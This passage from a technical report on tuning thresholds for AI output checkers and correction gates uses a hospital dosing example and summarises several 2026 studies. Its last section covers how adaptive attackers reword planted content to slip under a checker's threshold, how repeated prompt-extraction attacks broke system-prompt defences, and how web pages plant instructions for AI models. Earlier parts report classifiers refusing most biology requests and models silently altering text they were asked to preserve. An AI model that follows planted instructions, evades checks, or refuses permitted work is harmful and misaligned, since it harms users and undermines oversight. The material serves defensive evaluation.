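When the score is a count of votes, the designer can calculate both how many checkers to run and how many must agree. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their method repeated checking with regeneration. A model writes a draft, and n identical checkers each approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the draft goes out. Otherwise the model discards it and writes a new one, and the checkers vote again.

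The calculation starts from the share b of drafts that are bad and the rates at which a single checker approves good and bad drafts. The binomial formula turns those rates into p_g and p_b, the chances that a good or a bad draft wins at least k approvals out of n. If c is the cost of one check relative to one draft, then

Share of accepted outputs that are bad = b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)

Average cost per accepted output = (1 + n·c) / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)

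A program can try every pair of n and k and keep the cheapest one that reaches the target failure rate.

Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then received a scripted objection insisting on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62 times in 100. Checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, approved 73% of the good answers and 21% of the bad ones, and each check cost 29% as much as a draft. In the second task, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo was supposed to keep a passcode secret, but a hostile prompt got it to reveal the code 11 times in 50. Checkers approved 95% of the good replies and 18% of the bad ones, but each check cost 41% more than a draft.

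Putting the first task's rates into the formulas for six checkers gives the following:

| Approvals required | Good drafts replaced | Bad drafts replaced | Accepted outputs that are bad | Cost (one draft = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 64% | 37% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 89% | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 98% | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 51% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 15 |
| 6 | 85% | 99.99% | 0.08% | 48 |

A higher k requires more approvals to keep a draft, so this gate replaces more drafts and is less conservative. Replacing half of the good drafts is tolerable here because each new draft must also pass the vote, so a false correction mostly wastes computing time. In an ordinary edit gate, where nothing checks the replacement, a false edit rate of 51% would be far too high.

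In the experiments, each system ran until it had accepted 1,000 outputs. The failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6% in the first task and from 22% to 3.2% in the second. The first system cost 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked draft. Watts and Sokol report requiring approval from four of six checkers. They chose this setting so that errors would be common enough to count, although other settings would have been cheaper and safer. But the failure rates they predicted for the two tasks, 15.5% and 2.2%, are what the formula gives for three approvals. Four would give about 3.7% and 0.35%. The first system also accepted 42% of its drafts, close to the 43% expected with three approvals and well above the 31% expected with four. The experiments probably required only three approvals, so the results are not a reliable guide to how a four-vote majority performs.

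The simple formula treats all bad drafts as equally easy to catch, but some are much more convincing and get through more often. In the second task, it predicted a rate of 2.2%, just below the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate (2.3% to 4.5%). A second method, which Watts and Sokol recommend where there is enough data, gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. It predicted 4.2%, which is within the interval. This method also gives a higher estimate of the cost of reducing failures. Each tenfold cut in the first task's failure rate adds 9.9 times the cost of a draft, compared with 3.8 times under the simple formula.

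The projected failure rates for both methods are as low as one in a trillion, at 41 to 160 times the cost of a single draft. These projections extend a trend far beyond the data, which consist of 100 drafts for the first task and 50 for the second, all of them responses to a single prompt. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a rate would take three trillion outputs with no failures. The trend also depends on some good draft being more popular with the checkers than every bad one. If a bad draft is the most popular, requiring more votes makes it more likely to be selected.

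### Why thresholds don't carry over

A threshold is specific to the checker, the editor and the traffic that produced its data. EditVeto's threshold was fitted to rewrites from weaker editors, and it made the best competition entry worse. New traffic can do similar harm. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) set the thresholds of a check that withholds suspicious inputs to give a 5% false-alarm rate on development data. They measured rates of 8% to 18% on an unseen set of categories and in other languages.

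Even a change to the reference documents can affect whether a threshold remains valid. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a documentation page for the company's guardrails library, describes a checker that compares claims with a customer's documents and flags, but doesn't rewrite, those the documents contradict or fail to support. The customer must set a confidence threshold. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7, then moving towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags or towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors.

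OpenAI tested the checker on 300 statements about company filings, half of them false or unsupported. With GPT-4.1 mini as the checking model and a 1 MB document library, 85% of the flags were correct when the checker caught at least 95% of the bad statements. With a 105 MB library, 72% were correct at the same detection rate. Since half the statements were good, the share of good statements flagged must have risen from about 17% to about 37%. OpenAI attributes the decline to irrelevant documents, which a search of a larger library is more likely to return.

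The results don't include the threshold that produced these rates, so a customer who starts at 0.7 can't tell what false edit rate to expect. Precision is also inflated because half of the benchmark's statements are bad. For the smaller library, it would drop from 85% to about 23% if only 5% were bad. With the 1 MB library, GPT-4.1 mini's precision was identical at minimum detection rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, which suggests that the model gives only a few distinct confidence values. If so, a small change to the threshold may have no effect, while a slightly larger one may have a large effect.

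The right repair depends on what has changed. If only the base rate of bad outputs has changed, and good and bad outputs still score as they did before, a capped threshold needs no adjustment. A threshold based on cost does, because it relies on p, the probability that an output is bad. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds corrects p. Suppose the checker gives an answer a 50% chance of being bad when 5% of answers are bad. If the base rate drops to 0.5%, the odds fall from 1:1 to 19:199, and the chance falls to about 9%.

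If the mix of topics has changed, the designer can weight the old calibration cases to match the new traffic. If questions about children's doses rise from 10% to 20% of traffic, each such case counts twice as much, and the other cases count slightly less. Weighting can't help with a topic that the old data never covered.

When the scores themselves have shifted, the designer needs fresh labels. A few hundred may be enough to refit a simple curve that turns scores into probabilities, but confirming a cap of 0.1% still takes 3,000 good outputs.

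A system can also meet an overall cap while exceeding it for a small group. If 90% of the hospital's patients write in English and have a false edit rate of 0.05%, and the other 10% write in Portuguese and have a rate of 0.55%, the overall rate is exactly 0.1%. A separate threshold for each language would fix this, but each threshold would need its own calibration sample and test.

Some systems could adjust the threshold continuously. After each reviewed good output, the software raises the threshold by a large step if the gate edited the output, or lowers it by a tiny step if the gate left it alone. With a cap of 0.1%, the upward step is 999 times the downward one, so the two balance when one good output in a thousand gets edited. The method follows gradual drift without a full refit, but it needs a steady supply of reviewed outputs, and with wrong edits this rare it will react slowly. Anyone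 who can influence the reviews can also move the threshold.

### Thresholds in working services

ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, comes closest to the hospital's procedure. Its operators choose the highest false positive rate they will accept and set the threshold accordingly. The bot judges changes made by people, not by a language model, and corrects them by restoring the previous version of the page. Restoring an old version can bring back an old error but can't introduce a new one, so the bot is an unusually safe editor.

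The errors that remain under a cap can still be systematic. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a Wikipedia discussion page from the bot's trial, a developer attributed one false positive to the bot's failure to recognise HTML colour codes. Anyone who often edited coloured tables could have run into that fault repeatedly, whatever the average error rate across Wikipedia. The developer's remedy was to finish the page-reading software rather than change the threshold.

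At the other extreme, some AI companies accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous request. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its Claude Fable 5 model to detect risky work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier fires, the service usually sends the request to a less capable Opus model, which answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. The system is therefore only partly a gate on outputs, and the fallback model writes a new answer rather than repairing the old one.

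Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity classifiers, much larger than in any earlier launch. The classifiers deliberately fire on some requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In the cost rule, M is enormous and F is only the difference between the best model's answer and the second best's, so the threshold should be very low. Anthropic called the launch settings conservative, meaning cautious about misuse, which is the opposite of what "conservative" means for an edit threshold.

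The company's published rates are hard to compare with a false edit rate. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure combines correct interventions with mistaken ones. It also depends heavily on what people ask, so a customer in biotechnology could have learned very little from it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, and nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation firm Vals AI.

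The later figures are relative reductions. In August 2026, after rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that second reduction came from a policy change that allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities. Fewer false alarms are evidence of a better checker only if detection did not get worse. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no detection rate.

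An absolute figure exists for an earlier generation of classifiers, which refused requests instead of rerouting them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic and a 23% increase in computation, and describes both as limits on deployment. The refusal rate isn't quite a false positive rate either, because it includes correct refusals, but if harmful requests were much rarer than 0.38% of traffic, most of the refusals must have been mistakes.

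OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, in which automated monitors route suspicious cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. The company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no number. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI tells the user that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and lets the user choose whether to retry on a faster model that may be less capable.

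### Putting the gate into service

Before a new gate changes anything, it can run for a while on live traffic with its edits logged for reviewers but not applied, so users still see the original outputs. Reviewers can measure false edits by checking only the log, because it contains every edit the gate proposed. In the system with 10,000 outputs, 50 of them tampered, the strict gate proposes about 40 edits, so reviewers compare only 40 pairs of texts instead of 10,000. They would find about 10 false edits among some 9,950 good outputs, which puts the false edit rate below roughly 0.17% with 95% confidence.

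Missed errors are much harder to find this way. That gate leaves 20 bad outputs among the 9,960 it doesn't edit, or about one in 500, so reviewers would have to read about 1,500 unedited outputs to have a 95% chance of finding even one. They can check the cap with a trial on live traffic, but to measure what share of bad outputs the gate catches, they need a set of outputs already known to be bad.

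Once edits go live, the system should keep the original text, the proposed edit, the score, the threshold and the version of each component. With those records, a designer can calculate which edits would have been applied to the same traffic at any other threshold, and an investigator can tell edits that repaired the text from edits that corrupted it. A tampered original may still contain the attacker's instructions, so the archive should be kept where the model can't retrieve it.

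The log should record failures of the checker separately from low scores. If the checking model returns a malformed reply, OpenAI's guardrails library reports the output as not flagged, with a confidence of zero and an error message. A dashboard that counted only flags would make an outage of the checker look like a run of correct outputs. The designer has to decide in advance whether to release unchecked outputs. The hospital would probably hold back an unchecked dose.

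Users can help find false corrections only if they know a correction has happened. Anthropic's fallback shows a notice, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and lets users turn off automatic switching or report a mistake. According to Anthropic, the same switch is available for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The safeguard covering the development of frontier language models was initially hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made it visible after criticism, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

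Users also need to know that they can undo a correction. During ClueBot NG's trial, a user whose edit the bot had reverted complained that the warning was harsh and didn't make clear that they could restore their change. They also worried that trying again would make the bot treat them as more of a vandal. Wikipedia keeps every version of a page, so they could have restored the edit, though they didn't realize it.

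Reversals are useful evidence of false corrections, but they are unreliable as labels. A patient who reads a corrected dose usually can't tell which version was right, so few false dose corrections will lead to a complaint. People also undo good edits because they prefer their own wording, and an attacker would undo a repair deliberately. The hospital should have a pharmacist review each reversal before adding it to the calibration data.

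The threshold should be refitted on a set date, or sooner if there is a new model, checker, editor or prompt, a large addition to the document library, a new language or a new group of users. A change in the share of outputs edited each day is an easily tracked warning sign. If the hospital's gate normally edits 2% of answers and one week it edits 5%, either the answers have got worse or the scores have shifted, and a review of that week's edits should show which. When refitting, the hospital should score the stored originals, because the texts that patients received already contain the gate's edits and would make the system's outputs look better than they are.

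## Measuring damage to correct outputs

A cap on the false edit rate limits how often the gate overwrites good outputs, but not how much harm those edits do. If the hospital's gate makes ten false edits in a month, they could be harmless rewordings or wrong doses. To find out, the designer needs a *benign test*, in which outputs already confirmed as correct go through the whole system and people read every edit.

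### Building the benign test

A benign test contains only correct answers, so every edit is a false correction. The result therefore depends on accurate labels, which can't come from the checker. If the hospital built its test from answers the checker had approved, it would leave out the correct answers that the gate is most likely to overwrite, and the measured false edit rate would be close to zero. Pharmacists should confirm each answer against the leaflet without seeing its score.

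A random sample of good answers shows how often the gate will do damage in ordinary use, but it may contain very few answers that look wrong and aren't. The hospital should collect those separately, for example:

- an unusual but correct dose, such as a tablet taken once a week
- "0.01 g" where the leaflet says "10 mg"
- correct advice on a subject the leaflet doesn't cover
- a dose from the new edition of a leaflet when the checker still has the old one
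- a warning to staff that quotes an attacker's planted instruction
- an accurate record of someone else's mistake, such as "The patient reports taking 100 mg a day"

The last case is the most dangerous to get wrong, because an editor that changes 100 mg to 10 mg hides an overdose from the doctor.

The designer should report the two groups separately, since a combined rate would depend on how many suspicious answers the test set includes. It also helps to pair each suspicious answer with a plain version that differs only in the suspicious feature. If the gate edits 12 of 60 suspicious answers and 9 of their 60 plain versions, the feature probably has little effect on the gate's edits.

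The people judging the edits should see both versions of each output in random order, along with the evidence but not the score. For each pair, they record whether each version is right and whether the meaning changed. The checker shouldn't judge the edits, because it requested them and will tend to approve them. A second model is better, but it can make the same mistakes as the checker.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

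Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited a system that overwrites its own answers. They wrote 160 questions about four European guidelines on heart disease, 100 of them based on real patients' cases. GPT-5.4 answered from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages retrieved from the guidelines. If GPT-4.1-mini judged that a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix that claim, for up to three rounds. The decision to rewrite therefore depended on a yes-or-no verdict about each claim, not on a numerical score.

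The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each one three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checking, the checker flagged 606 claims. The researchers audited all of them by hand:

| Retrieval set-up | Claims flagged | Real errors | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the relevant guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
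| Small passages from the relevant section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Of the 322 flagged claims that weren't counted as real errors, 235 agreed with the guidelines and the checker had misjudged them. A further 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of a guideline. Counting those 37 as errors would raise the overall precision from 47% to 53%.

GPT-5.4, used as a second checker, agreed that 383 of the 606 flagged claims were wrong, so an evaluation that relied on it would have put precision at 63%. It repeated 113 of the first checker's 235 misjudgements. The human labels have a weakness too. A practising doctor reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the researchers had provisionally marked as real errors, and moved 3 to another category. The study describes no similar review of the claims marked as correct, so the doctor's review could lower the measured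 precision but not raise it.

Many of the 606 flags concerned the same claim in different runs or set-ups. Grouping them leaves 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors and 75 were correct claims that the checker had misjudged. Correction affected those two groups as follows:

| Result of correction | Real errors | Correct claims misjudged by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
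| Weakened until the checker accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Left as it was | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The repair rate was about 64% and the damage rate about 20%. If weakening a correct claim also counts as damage, the damage rate rises to 43%. Counting it may be fair, since a doctor who reads that a treatment "may be considered" isn't told that the guideline recommends it.

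### How correction can cause a third of the errors and still help

The checker still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers. Correction had introduced 17 of them (35%). But only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained any of the 49 errors.

About half of the checker's flags were mistaken, but it flagged only around 2% of the correct claims because it rarely intervened, accepting 14,274 claims and flagging 606. Among the distinct claims, correction repaired 38 errors and spoiled 15 correct claims, so it was worthwhile unless spoiling a correct claim is more than about 2.5 times as bad as leaving an error.

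The 35% is also a share of the errors that remained after most of the flagged ones had been removed. If the system had fixed the 26 original errors that it failed to resolve, the answers would have been better, but correction would have been responsible for 17 of the remaining 23 errors, or 74%. To measure how much damage an editor does, a designer should divide the errors it introduces by the number of good claims or the number of edits, not by the number of surviving errors.

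The 1.7% figure greatly understates how many answers contained an error, because it counts only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. To estimate what the checker had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 wrong claims, or one for roughly every four answers. By that estimate, the 284 real errors that the checker flagged were about 39% of all errors, though the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%.

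Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 errors to 32 answers with errors. This compares a count of claims with a count of answers. Counted in claims, known errors fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. The 49 excludes errors that correction introduced and the checker then accepted.

### Pooling runs as a looser threshold

A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors. Counting an error as caught if any of three runs flagged it is a looser threshold, and it raised the detection rate to between 71% and 80%. Requiring all three runs to flag an error would have caught only five or six of the 59.

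A looser threshold normally produces more false flags, but the study doesn't report how many the pooled runs produced. In the set-up with the highest precision, the three runs made a total of 76 false flags, about 25 each. Pooling them would leave roughly 25 if every run made the same mistakes, and up to 76 if all the mistakes were different. The researchers recommend running the check three times where detection matters, because it costs only a few cents per question. That estimate doesn't count the correct claims that the extra false flags would spoil.

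The audit does show the cost of pooling the four retrieval set-ups:

| Set-ups that must flag the claim | Distinct claims flagged | Real errors | Edit precision | Share of the 59 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
| At least two | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

Requiring one vote instead of four catches 28 more errors and adds 77 false flags. The 100% in the top row is true by definition, because the 59 errors are the ones that at least one set-up flagged. The table excludes errors that every set-up missed.

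Pooling set-ups is also closer than pooling runs to what an edit gate would do. The four set-ups checked the same draft within each run, whereas the three runs appear to have started from different drafts. A run may have failed to flag an error because its draft didn't contain it, so the low single-run figures may be partly due to changes in the model's answers as well as an unreliable checker. To measure the effect of repeated checking, a designer should run the checker several times on one fixed set of answers and count both kinds of flag.

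### What each measure hides

Suppose a team tests a gate on 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. The gate edits 150 of the bad outputs, repairing 120 and leaving 30 still bad. It also edits 100 of the good ones, spoiling 60 and harmlessly rewording 40. Different measures give very different impressions of this result:

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Net accuracy | Rises from 80% to 86% | The 60 spoiled outputs |
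| Wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes | 120 and 60 | Failed repairs, harmless rewordings and the seriousness of each change |
| Preservation score | 92.5% | Whether the gate repaired anything |
| F0.5 | 50 out of 100 | How many good outputs the gate spoiled |

*Net accuracy* is the share of outputs that are correct after correction, usually compared with the share before. It rose six points here, but correction broke one good output for every two bad ones it repaired. EditVeto's preference score also conceals such losses, because a passage that gets better cancels out one that gets worse.

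The gain may turn into a loss if a smaller share of outputs is bad. The gate fixed 60% of the bad outputs and spoiled 7.5% of the good ones. If only 50 of the next 1,000 outputs are bad, the same rates mean it will fix 30 and spoil about 71, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 91%. A team that had recorded only the six-point gain could not predict this drop.

*Transition counts* avoid the problem by listing wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes separately. They are most useful with the number of right and wrong outputs before correction, because the team can then calculate rates and apply them to a different mix of right and wrong outputs. A misplaced comma and a tenfold overdose still count the same, so someone has to grade the right-to-wrong changes by severity. One person could grade 60 of them in an afternoon.

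A *preservation score* is the share of correct outputs that are still correct after editing. In the example, 740 of the 800 correct outputs are still correct, so the score is 92.5%. A gate that never edits anything scores 100%, so a preservation score means little unless it is reported with a detection or repair rate.

Some preservation scores measure how similar the text is, not whether the content is still right. They can be badly misleading, because changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds one character, while a harmless rewording may replace half the sentence. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) dealt with this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by writing separate comparison software for each of 52 kinds of document. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but heavily penalises a change from 200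 g to 800 g. General-purpose similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the software's scores.

*F0.5* is the usual measure in grammar correction. It combines precision P, the share of the system's edits that match a human corrector's, with recall R, the share of the human's edits that the system made:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall because a needless change to a correct sentence annoys a writer more than a missed error does. When Goto and colleagues required eight versions to agree on an edit, Llama-3.1-8B's F0.5 on web text with few errors rose by 14 points. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, would have risen by only about 5.

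Even with that weighting, F0.5 can give the same score to editors that do very different amounts of damage. Suppose a text needs 100 corrections. One editor makes 50 edits, of which 30 are right, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 30%. Another makes 100 edits, of which 50 are right, so its precision and recall are both 50%. Both editors have an F0.5 of 50%, but the second makes 50 wrong edits, compared with 20 for the first.

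F0.5 is also uninformative on a test where no corrections are needed, because every edit is wrong and precision is zero whether the editor makes one edit or a thousand. The score also counts any edit that differs from the human's as an error, even if it's equally good. For a gate that acts on doses, the hospital would learn more from counting how many good answers were edited and how many were made wrong.

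### Corrections that nobody asked for

Some editors change text they were supposed to leave alone. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones, then asked models to summarise or rephrase the texts. In one illustration, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A faithful summary repeats the mistake, but some models silently correct it. The study had no edit gate, but it shows what a model may do when it rewrites text containing an error it was meant to preserve.

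For the substitutions, the researchers used either software that picked a word with a related meaning or a language model that picked a plausible alternative. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Task and type of substitution | Wrong detail kept | Right detail restored | Both appear | Neither appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, software | 10.7% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 83.3% |
| Summary, language model | 18.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 78.3% |
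| Rephrasing, software | 41.6% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 46.3% |
| Rephrasing, language model | 51.8% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 44.0% |

Restoration rates look low mainly because the models left out most of the details. When a detail the software had replaced appeared in some form in GPT-4o's summaries, the model restored the right one about 32% of the time, compared with about 10% for the language model's more plausible substitutions. Larger models in the same family generally restored more, perhaps because they store more facts, but the small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate in summaries of the software-altered texts.

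Li and colleagues identified restorations by searching for the two names, with no human check. Some restorations may not have come from the model's own knowledge, since it may have found the right name elsewhere in the same text. When the researchers excluded details that appeared more than once, the restoration rate for the opening quarter of the texts altered by the language model fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the software's substitutions. A similar instruction would suit a hospital editor that handles patients' own reports, but halving a dangerous error rate may still leave it too high.

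Damage can also spread beyond the part of a document that needs changing. Laban and colleagues gave 19 models editing jobs that could be undone, such as splitting an accounts file by type of expense and then merging the parts back together. A perfect editor would return the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost an average of about 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%.

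These were large, user-requested edits with no check to reject bad ones, so the rates don't predict the damage from a one-line correction. The pattern of damage is more relevant. About 80% of the loss came from occasional failures that lowered the score by at least ten points in a single round trip, while many other round trips were almost perfect. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into it, which a reader is less likely to notice. An average preservation score of 97% could therefore mean slight damage to every document or severe damage to a few. Besides the average, the designer should report the share of outputs that lost more than some fixed amount, and have people read the worst cases.

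Longer tests matter if the gate may edit the same text repeatedly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Four of the models scored about six points lower on average when given tools for editing files, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic set-up.

### Finding faults in clean data

A model that looks for errors may make some up. In *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model read records of a simple board game and decided which guards to put around the player. The guards blocked or repaired the player's moves, so the study tested defences around an agent rather than edits to finished outputs. One guard enforced a "special rule" that didn't exist in the game.

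When every move was legal and nothing stood out, the five models never chose that guard in 60 runs. When some games happened to contain legal repeated moves to the same square, they chose it in 15 of 60 runs, usually saying that the repeated moves broke a rule. One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general.

In the controls, the false alarms disappeared when the instructions no longer described the games as "failing", when the model was told that the legality labels were complete, and when the pattern, such as a shared column, didn't resemble a rule in familiar board games. An editor prompted with "Fix the errors in this answer" is in a similar position to a model told that it is looking at failing games. A neutral prompt, such as "Correct the answer only if the leaflet contradicts it", is therefore worth testing on the same benign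 set.

In a second experiment, the model added guards over four rounds. A rule that accepted any guard that didn't lower the score accepted the useless guard 11 times out of 60. Another rule accepted a guard only if the model named a game in which it would have prevented a failure and software confirmed the failure. This rule always accepted the useful guards and never accepted the useless one. Similarly, an edit gate could require the editor to cite the passage that conflicts with the original.

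Wang and colleagues also tested defences against prompt injection, and their account shows how easily a benign test can go wrong. In the first version, models added a defence in 59 of 60 runs, but the supposedly harmless data contained real injected instructions, so the defences were justified. A later version used harmless sentences with words like "password" and "transfer", and models added defences in 29 of 60 runs. However, the researchers had assigned the sentences to software tools at random, so some outputs looked out of place for their tool. They then matched the outputs to suitable tools and added a comparison set with ordinary nouns. Models added defences in 12 of 60 runs with the security words and 9 of 60 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

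Without the human review and the matched comparison, the study would have reported that models almost always overreact to harmless text. The hospital's suspicious cases need both checks. Two people should agree that each case is harmless, and its source, format and layout should match those of real traffic.

### Gains that come from formatting

A test can also make an editor look more useful than it is, because scoring software may count tidier formatting as a repair. *The Calibration Floor* separates this effect from real changes in the answers:

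Total change in accuracy = content change + format recovery − format loss

*Content change* is the share of all outputs that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. It includes only answers the software could read both before and after revision. *Format recovery* is the share of all outputs that went from unreadable to right, and *format loss* is the share that went from right to unreadable.

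Suppose an editor revises 1,000 answers. Among the answers that are readable both before and after editing, it corrects 15 wrong ones and makes 25 right ones wrong. It also makes 60 unreadable answers readable and right, and makes 5 right answers unreadable. Accuracy rises by 15 − 25 + 60 − 5 = 45 answers, or 4.5 percentage points. But the content change is −1 point, because the editor made more readable answers wrong than it corrected. The whole gain came from tidier formatting.

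The study applied this calculation to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and revised their own answers. Format effects were larger than content effects in the 12 combinations where unreadable first answers were common enough to matter. Format effects made revision seem harmful when prompts often caused a model to run out of space before finishing its revision, and helpful with improved prompts, where most of the remaining unreadable answers were first drafts. The content change was small in both cases.

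An unreadable draft might have contained a wrong answer that the revision really fixed. To test this, the researchers kept each model's existing reasoning and forced the model to finish with a readable answer, such as a single option letter. Across 14 combinations, this typically removed 71% of the difference between the total change and the content change. A gap remained in the two combinations with the largest apparent gains, so formatting may not fully explain those gains. The content measure is also imperfect, because revision affects which answers are readable both before and after it.

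The same pattern was more extreme in much larger models. Total gains reached 27.5 points, with no content change in any of five tests. This is weak evidence about large models, because four of the tests exceeded the study's limit on unreadable answers and caps on free access to the models left some data incomplete.

The hospital could make the same mistake if its scoring software looks for a number followed by "mg". The software would mark "ten milligrams" as wrong, and an edit to "10 mg" would look like a repair even though the dose is the same. To prevent this, the hospital can apply the same formatting step to the original and edited answers before scoring them, and have a pharmacist read any answers the software still can't interpret.

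## Testing the gate against attackers

Teams usually test the gate against attacks by measuring its detection rate on a fixed set of tampered outputs. This rate tends to overstate protection because a real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a gate catches 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who tries n times fails only if the gate catches every attempt, so

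Chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

For ten tries, this comes to 65%. A higher detection rate only delays the attacker:

| Detection rate for one attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the attacker resubmits the same text and the checker always gives it the same score, ten tries are no better than one. But a 90% detection rate could mean that the gate always catches nine out of ten kinds of attack and always misses the other. An attacker who finds that kind can reuse it indefinitely.

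An adaptive attacker also learns from each failure. The hospital's gate has a threshold of 0.80, so it overwrites a planted dose that scores 0.94, but the same false dose worded differently might score 0.79 and survive. The attacker can tell from the final answer whether the planted dose survived, without seeing the score.

The designer can limit the number of attempts. If the hospital blocks a source after three caught attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 65% to 27%. This works only if the hospital can tell that the attempts came from the same source.

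Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short test can miss in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round that built on whatever had worked before. Most of the defences were instructions to the chatbot or filters on the user's message, not gates on its output. One of them, the "sandwich" defence, repeats the security rules at the start and end of the prompt. Over 25 rounds, 0.4% of attacks extracted any of the prompt, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 277 rounds, the figures were 3.8% and 0.95.

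The other four defences of this kind also reached 0.9 or higher, and the weakest did so after 39 rounds. Scores usually stayed near zero for most of the campaign and then jumped in a single round, so a team watching the trend would have had little warning.

### A gate on retrieved pages

Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, tested a gate at several thresholds. Their system answered 1,000 questions using forum-style web pages, some containing planted instructions to the model, such as to promote a product. A small decision model, Kev-4B, scored each retrieved page for whether it instructed an AI, and the gate dropped pages that scored above the threshold. The gate acts before the model writes anything, so dropping a harmless page is its equivalent of a false correction.

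The researchers also tested the gate alongside three other defences: stripping hidden elements from pages, standardising unusual characters, and asking the model to cite a source for every sentence. Attack success is the share of 986 attacked questions whose answers showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

| Threshold | Attack success, gate alone | Attack success, gate and other defences | Harmless instruction pages dropped |
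|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 27.9% | 13.6% | None |
| 0.70 | 24.3% | 10.1% | Not reported |
| 0.50 | 16.8% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.35 | 10.2% | 2.9% | 27.4% |

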